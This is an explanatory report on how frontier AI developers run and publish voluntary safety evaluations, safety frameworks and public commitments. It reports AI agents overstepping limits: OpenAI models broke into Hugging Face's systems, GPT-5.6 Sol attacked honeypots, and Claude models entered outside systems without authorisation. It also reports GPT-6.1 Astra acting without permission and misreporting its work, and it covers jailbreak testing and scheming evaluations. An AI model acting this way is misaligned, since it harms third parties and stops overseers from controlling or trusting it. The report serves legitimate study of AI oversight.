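# Voluntary safety evaluations at frontier AI developers: what they test, which criteria they stress and what they publish

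## What a safety evaluation is and when it is voluntary

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of the protections around it, meant to help judge what harm the model could do. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests cover misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, while others cover the model's own conduct, such as lying to users or working around restrictions. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run most of these tests themselves before release. They also choose the tests, decide which scores count as alarming and write the public reports on the results.

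### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026 Anthropic announced two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes in more than 200 pages how the company tested them. One line of reasoning in it starts with a feared harm and ends with a decision about release.

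Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that could give someone with an undergraduate science degree enough help to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean trying to build a weapon, so Anthropic uses substitute tasks. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a multiple-choice test from the nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question presents a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next. The questions target knowledge that matters in the laboratory and is hard to find through a web search.

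A model that refuses to answer such questions scores badly even if it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore took several scores for this group of tests from a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable.

A score of 0.58 on a virology quiz doesn't by itself show whether the model could help an amateur make a weapon, so Anthropic considered it alongside other evidence. On two long tasks that required the model to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, against a mark of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at DNA-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, well short of even the "low concern" mark. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities may cross the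 CB-1 threshold. It treated the model as though they did and applied the matching protections, which include classifiers that screen conversations in real time and security against theft of the model. Anthropic reported the scores, the marks and its reasoning in the system card.

The VCT score probably did not matter much to that decision. Anthropic already treated earlier models as CB-1, and the previous one, Mythos 5, had scored 0.59 on the same test. The research group Epoch AI raised a similar doubt about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had strengthened its protections for that model because it could not clearly rule out the danger, which requires less evidence than showing that the danger exists.

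Tests can also change a company's plans. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

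### Four kinds of evaluation

The tests fall into four kinds, according to what the evaluator wants to learn:

- A capability evaluation tests whether a model is able to do something dangerous. Example: ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%.
- A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. Example: OpenAI placed tempting targets ("honeypots") around very hard hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none.
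- A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections hold against misuse. Example: OpenAI put forbidden cyber requests to its models using prompts designed to defeat refusals ("jailbreaks"). Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.
- An uplift trial compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model. Example: in a 2025 trial recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

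An uplift trial measures harmful capability uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. If people with the model produce a plan worth 60 points and people with a search engine produce one worth 55, the uplift is 5 points. A capability evaluation does not subtract a baseline in this way, so a high score on the VCT does not by itself show that the model makes anyone more dangerous.

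Evaluators can use the same material to measure a model's ability, by counting the tasks it solves, or its propensity to cheat, by counting its attempts. OpenAI, for example, made its honeypots from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a capability evaluation.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are the developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* has headings for capability, safeguards and uplift but none for propensity. These headings suit cases where the danger is a malicious user better than cases where models work for long stretches on their own.

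No kind of evaluation can replace another. Astra's refusal rate doesn't measure how much damage the model could do in the 8.5% of cases where it complied. Its ExploitBench score measures an ability, but not how easily a member of the public could get access to it.

### The safety framework and the system card

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit evaluator, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds are described in words, like the one for CB-1, though xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on numerical scores.

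A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and results. Anthropic's card covers seven areas, including weapons and the model's welfare. Developers also revise cards after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and the change log lists revisions on three later dates that month. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule. These cover all its models together and discuss the protections in more depth.

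The framework sets the criterion and the card applies it, so a reader needs both. The finding "does not cross CB-2", which Anthropic also reached for Mythos 5.1, is informative only to readers who know that CB-2 means a model can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

### Four degrees of voluntariness

People often call all this testing voluntary, or, since new laws took effect, mandatory. Both words cover too much.

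The most voluntary test is one that nobody asks for, and OpenAI's honeypot test comes close. OpenAI devised it after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while running ExploitGym. No statute names such a test. The framework did call for safeguards against a model as capable as Astra acting on its own, so OpenAI needed some evidence about this, but it chose the design itself. If it had never built the honeypots, nobody outside the company would have known that a result was missing.

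A developer may also promise a test in public. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has committed to regularly evaluating its models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Damage to its reputation may be the only consequence a company faces for breaking such a promise. One example is the pledge to work with an outside evaluator, which six companies signed at the White House in 2026, as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

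California now requires large frontier developers to disclose the results of many tests they had previously only promised to run, though it still leaves the choice of tests to them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write a framework, comply with it, and publish summaries of the assessments it made under that framework, with their results, when it releases a new model. The statute specifies no test or score and refers only to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". Anthropic's CB-1 assessment is a current example. California law did not require virology questions, but once Anthropic's framework led to the assessment, the company had to publish a summary, which it may do in a system card. One drawback of this arrangement is that a developer has fewer obligations if its framework is vague.

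At the far end is a test the law requires. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114* calls on providers of models that pose systemic risks to perform "the necessary model evaluations", including adversarial testing, and leaves open whether insiders or independent outsiders do the work. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission (2026) has been able to enforce the duties on these providers, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, fills in the detail. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

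- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

Providers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. They must set that level in advance, and their evaluations must be "state-of-the-art", which gives a regulator grounds to object. But a provider that must test for biological risk, for example, can choose which test to use.

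A state can go further and write the test itself. China comes closer to this with the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that supports the registration and testing of AI services. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions it should refuse. The standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so it is a poor guide to how a government would specify a test for weapons or hacking.

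Most frontier models in late 2026 must undergo some testing in at least one jurisdiction, but their developers still largely decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what counts as a pass.

### Four ways for a result to go missing

That freedom matters because a developer can use it, or make mistakes with it, in several ways that look alike to outsiders. For example, the developer of Larch, an invented model, might run five tests.

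| Test | What the developer did | What the system card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Ran the test with full effort. Larch scored 45%; experts average 30%. | Both figures |
| Hacking tasks | Allowed one attempt per task and no tools. Larch solved 10%. With tools and ten attempts it would have solved 60%. | "10%" |
| Political persuasion | Never ran the test. | Nothing |
| Deception | Ran the test. Larch lied to users in 20% of cases. | Nothing |
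| Jailbreaks | Ran two sets. Larch refused 99% of crude requests and 70% of skilled attacks. | 99% in the summary, 70% in an appendix |

The virology test was done properly, although its result is unfavorable. The developer did not test persuasion and tested hacking only weakly. Both are examples of selective testing, which means choosing which tests to run, and under which conditions, in a way that shapes the result. Leaving out the deception score is selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others. The jailbreak results show selective emphasis, because the developer published both numbers but gave the more favorable one more prominence than the evidence warrants.

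A reader who has only the right-hand column cannot distinguish the persuasion case from the deception case, because the card mentions neither. Yet in one case the developer knows nothing, and in the other it knows something alarming. The hacking score misleadingly suggests that the model has little talent for hacking, and the reader would need the number of attempts and the list of tools to recognise the problem. Even a card that included these details would not necessarily describe a good test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising how developers report evaluations, warns that developers may treat complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation. Only the jailbreak problem can be detected from the card itself, by reading the appendix.

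All of this could happen without bad faith, and the reader would see the same card. Larch's developer may have known of no persuasion test worth running. The hacking team may have run out of time. The deception score may have come from faulty grading software, and whoever wrote the summary may have chosen the 99% because last year's card used the same measure.

Real cards contain both errors and judgement calls. OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. It also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them, scoring so high that the tests could no longer be used to distinguish between models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic lists "expert red teaming and uplift trials" among its methods, but its account of the human-run results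 describes no comparison between people with and without the model. The most likely explanation is loose wording, since experts did rate the uplift they thought the model gave, but an outsider cannot rule out that Anthropic skipped a trial or ran one and left it out of the card.

A harder case in the same card concerns manipulation. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, set to run an influence campaign, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as its targets. Anthropic reported the result in its summary, and its reasons are respectable, but they also favour the company. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the incentive to present systems favourably. That incentive can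 bias results without anyone intending it, if a team rechecks unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones.

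## Public promises to test and the case for self-regulation

A company is less free to skip an awkward test if it has publicly promised to run it. Frontier developers made such promises to governments in July 2023, May 2024 and September 2026. None of these promises is legally binding, so their value depends on whether companies keep them, especially when doing so becomes expensive.

### Three sets of commitments

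In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

One of the eight commitments is to red-team new models, which means attacking them in search of flaws, using both staff and outsiders. This should cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber capabilities, autonomous control of systems, and risks to society and national security. Another commitment is to publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety evaluations. The text sets no minimum amount of red-teaming, and it requires no testing of models below a certain strength. At first it covered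 only models stronger than any already released, and from September 2023 it covered models stronger than the company's own best.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised better risk management, more accountability and more transparency. The Frontier Model Forum regards safety frameworks as the core of these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. Six of the Seoul signatories were not among the twelve: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

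The newest promise is the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies, whom Infosecurity Magazine lists: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in both 2023 and 2024, are not on the list. The accord describes four layers of control:

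- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

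The accord has no penalties. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also doesn't create a common or government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which could affect the audit's independence.

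The accord also lacks a standard for the auditor to apply. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what it intends, so weak controls that work as designed could pass. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers mentions publishing them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it may make sense to make the measures law later.

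Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But apart from the meetings on standards, the companies have no role in checking one another under the four layers.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues studied how well companies had kept the 2023 commitments, in a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red-teaming and whether it reports safety evaluations. They then scored all 16 companies on each indicator, giving a point if the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole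 team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% overall, 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would copy to steal a trained model. Eleven of the 16 got zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Companies scored next worst on third-party reporting, which includes paying outsiders to find flaws. They averaged 34.4%, and half got zero.

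Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. But all 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

These scores are better evidence of what companies have shown publicly than of what they have done, and they could be too low or too high. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not publish the evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Scores could be too high because the researchers gave points for fairly modest steps where the wording of a commitment was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents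 the detection of some abuse.

It also does not measure whether the promises changed what companies did. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, raised this problem in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Companies were doing more red-teaming, but he said it was unclear whether they would have done it without the promises.

Stelling and colleagues graded the promises in the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, not whether companies kept them. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young field, but a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise much more without devising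 new commitments.

### Weakened pledges to pause

A promise to test matters most if a bad result forces the developer to stop something. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models reached higher capability levels. Anthropic wrote in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind.

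The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company developed classifiers that block dangerous content, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. But in February 2026, before any model had reached the higher levels, it dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay development only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, and only in two situations:

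- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

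Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone; the research organisation RAND had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

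The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it gave its reasons in public. Still, a pledge to pause is meant for the moment when pausing requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it expected that moment to come.

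OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. After the change it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could adjust its requirements in response to a rival only if overall risk did not rise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company's models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm, but that it would soon have to rely on safeguards. This is a reason to allow "high risk" releases with safeguards, but it does not explain why a rival's behaviour should matter.

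The same framework commits OpenAI to stop further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. This pledge became relevant with Astra in summer 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its slowdown had included a two-week pause in part of its training. It announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Sixteen days later, OpenAI released Astra with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold did slow the company down, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate and therefore when a halt ends.

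Google DeepMind loosened its framework in the third version. Stelling and colleagues found that this version allows the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models, which the second version did not. Some thresholds also became vaguer. The second version referred to AI research accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, while the third refers only to "historical rates". xAI committed in February 2025 to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but had dropped that commitment by August. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

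In Meta's case, by contrast, Stelling and colleagues record no weakening over time. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a dangerous model may fall below it if another company's model is equally dangerous.

### The argument for self-regulation

"They're going to police themselves," Trump said of the companies after the accord, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. The case for letting them do so has three premises:

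1. Developers know their models best, so they are best placed to test them.
2. Reputation, customers and liability punish developers that test badly.
3. Fixed rules would soon be out of date.

If all three are true, a law that specified tests would add little safety and might get in the way of better testing.

The claim that **developers know their models best** is largely true. A developer can study a model for months before outsiders know it exists, and can test versions that don't refuse requests. But developers can misjudge their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

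Outside testers can also get different results from the developer. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different things, but someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have too favourable a view of the model.

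Knowing a model well is also not enough to justify self-regulation. It helps a company design a test, but it gives the company no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

**One premise of the case for self-regulation is that companies that test badly will damage their reputations, lose customers or face liability.** Trump appealed to this premise when he said of the signatories, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Companies do respond to visible accidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and promised to spend more on safety. But a weak test that doesn't lead to an accident may never hurt the company, because customers can't see that it was weak.

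Judging by Wang and colleagues' scores, market pressure also seems to reward reports of what a model can do more than evidence of thorough testing. As for liability, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

**Fixed rules would soon be out of date.** The companies' own policies are good evidence for this. Anthropic's has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The company revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July because the threshold had proved hard to define. In 2024 it changed its schedule for comprehensive testing from every three months to every six because it found that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests.

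However, voluntary rules also go out of date. Axios reported that most of the framework OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026 dated to 2023. A law can also be binding without specifying tests. California and the EU leave the choice of test to the developer, so developers can adopt a better test without a new law. Although the premise is a good argument against writing particular virology questions into a statute, it is a weak argument against requiring companies to test for biological risk.

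### When OpenAI held back a model

OpenAI gave the argument some support on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model fell just short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Mint reports that in tests it sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of overstepping. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CNBC that for models it ships to users "we have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

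OpenAI ran the tests, found the results unacceptable and gave up a planned launch, with no sign in these reports that a regulator forced it to. That is how self-regulation should work. OpenAI was also well placed to find the problem, since it concerned how the model behaves over long tasks.

But the circumstances made restraint easier than usual. OpenAI had been under heavy scrutiny since July. Earlier that month, Anthropic had called on developers to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea. OpenAI also still had new products to sell, having released two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more were coming soon. The public statements quoted in these reports give no score or pass mark, so it is hard to tell whether a later model has met the same standard. One cancelled launch also does not show how often companies release models with similar problems,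 because outsiders may not hear about a model that a company passes too easily.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

None of the three premises addresses competition, which is the main reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge. A developer may know its model well, care about its reputation and keep its tests up to date, and still release a risky model because it expects a rival to do so first.

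Making commitments conditional on what rivals do protects a careful company from falling behind without any gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But Stelling and colleagues warn that such conditions link companies' standards to one another. Suppose one developer releases a model with poor protection against misuse. A second developer can then argue that its own model adds little risk, and relax its safeguards. A third can now compare itself with two lax rivals. Each step may look reasonable, but all three end up with weaker protections than they first promised. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would limit this, but OpenAI would itself judge whether the condition had been met.

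Anthropic concludes in its policy that the industry-wide measures it recommends would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, instead of leaving them to regulate themselves, and decided whether their safety arguments were good enough.

### Why companies adopt tests

Companies have documented some of their reasons for testing. The clearest reason is a recent accident, such as the one that prompted OpenAI's honeypot test. The accord's language about hacking also followed disclosures by three of its signatories.

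Anthropic has also said that in 2023 it wanted its policy to force its growing staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that it hoped other companies would copy the policy and lawmakers would build on it. This account flatters the company, but some of it can be checked. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a significantly better protection at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it.

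Other motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is thinner:

- **Forestalling law.** Eastland writes that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules". That is a reporter's description, not a reason that a signatory gave. Anthropic's stated aim was the opposite, to encourage legislation.
- **Winning customers.** The accord speaks of building trust with customers. This shows that the signatories want to be seen as trustworthy, but not that customers choose between models on the basis of safety tests.
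- **Access to government.** OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, well before the current federal testing framework. What they expected in return is a matter of conjecture. Trump praised Amodei at the signing of the accord, having rebuked him earlier that month, so cooperation may at least bring goodwill.
- **Staff belief.** Employees who worry about AI may push for tests or prefer to work for companies that run them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring, which is indirect evidence for this.

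These motives can influence which tests a company chooses. Accidents draw attention to dangers that have already appeared, and companies that imitate their rivals adopt tests already in use. Neither motive gives a company much reason to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. That may help explain why Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve companies' frameworks at zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and none above 10%.

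## Which evaluations developers have adopted

The leading developers largely test for the same dangers, as would be expected of companies that copy one another's tests and react to the same accidents. They all test for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fewer test for manipulation, and controlled trials with people are rare. The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026.

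### How the institute made the index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from public documents, including system cards, research papers and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

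Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted. In risk assessment, the area that covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies publish and has to assume their official reports are true. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that tests badly from one that discloses little.

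The institute's own views may have affected the grades too. The index ends by calling for companies to honour their promises to pause even if rivals don't, and for outside checks to replace self-governance. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The graders include Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. Readers who disagree with these positions have some reason to discount the grades. The grading sheets are more useful here because they list the tests each company published, usually with page numbers.

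### What the nine companies reported

The table below summarises those sheets. "Yes" means the developer published tests of that risk for the model named at the top of the column, and a dash means the institute found none.

| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) | DeepSeek (V4) | Z.ai (GLM-5) | Alibaba Cloud (Qwen 3.5 Max) | Mistral (Large 3) |
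|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Score only | – | – |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Scheming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Manipulation | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Uplift trial on this model | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

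Five of the nine developers reported tests for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. Four reported tests of automated AI research, in which models do the work of AI researchers and so speed up their successors' development. The same four tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had separate tests of manipulation. No developer reported an uplift trial on its model in the table.

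The five companies that reported tests for severe risks are also the five that have published a safety framework. Having a framework may lead a company to test, or companies that worry about these risks may do both.

Several cells need qualification:

- Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real open-source software. It presented this as a measure of skill and not as part of a risk assessment.
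- xAI tested Grok 4.1 for deception and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both are relevant to scheming and manipulation, but they cover only a small part of either.
- Meta has no entry for manipulation, but it did test social engineering, or tricking people into helping an attacker, among its cyber tests.
- Alibaba Cloud has no entry for scheming, yet the institute's reviewers praised it for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its peers.

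### How much work a "yes" can represent

The amount of testing behind a "yes" varies widely. For biology, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, 108 questions about laboratory protocols and 156 about experiments that had gone wrong, as well as on tasks in protein and DNA design. It compared some scores with those of people with PhDs. Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 4.7 and also had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe it. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on questions about laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry, but did not state which risk level the model had reached.

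The cyber tests differ in a similar way. OpenAI built 15 simulated networks for GPT-5.5 to attack from start to finish. Google DeepMind used 50 challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance, and later added harder ones that simulate a whole attack. xAI reported two standard tests, including Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that Anthropic and Meta also used. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of Anthropic's selected Cybench puzzles on the first attempt, and Anthropic said that the latest models had saturated nearly all tests of this type.

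Developers use different kinds of evidence to assess whether models can automate AI research. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed its senior staff by at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven research tasks in RE-Bench, each of which takes a human engineer several hours, and left out the other two because they need internet access. Anthropic ran similar tests but instead based its decision on whether its models' abilities were improving faster than before and whether Opus 4.7 could replace its researchers. A senior official judged the second question by talking with staff and observing their work.

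Using real work as evidence makes sense, since a model could do well on short tasks and still be a poor researcher. But outsiders can't repeat a judgement based on a company's internal experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion in this area for a later model, Mythos 5.2. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

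Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measure different things when they test for manipulation. Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. It had a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals run two simulated campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to polarise a country, and concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps. Google DeepMind tests whether a model's messages persuade people, which a dangerous campaign would also require. In its study, real people talked to a model, and the odds that they changed a belief were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison group without AI.

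Some evidence suggests that developers imitate each other's choice of tests. Four of the five developers that tested for biological risk used virology questions from SecureBio, and three of the five that tested for cyber risk used Cybench. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were companies' own internal tests. Two companies may therefore both report biology tests without publishing any comparable scores.

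### What newer models have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June. Their newer cards cover many of the same risks and provide more evidence on how the models behave when they work on their own.

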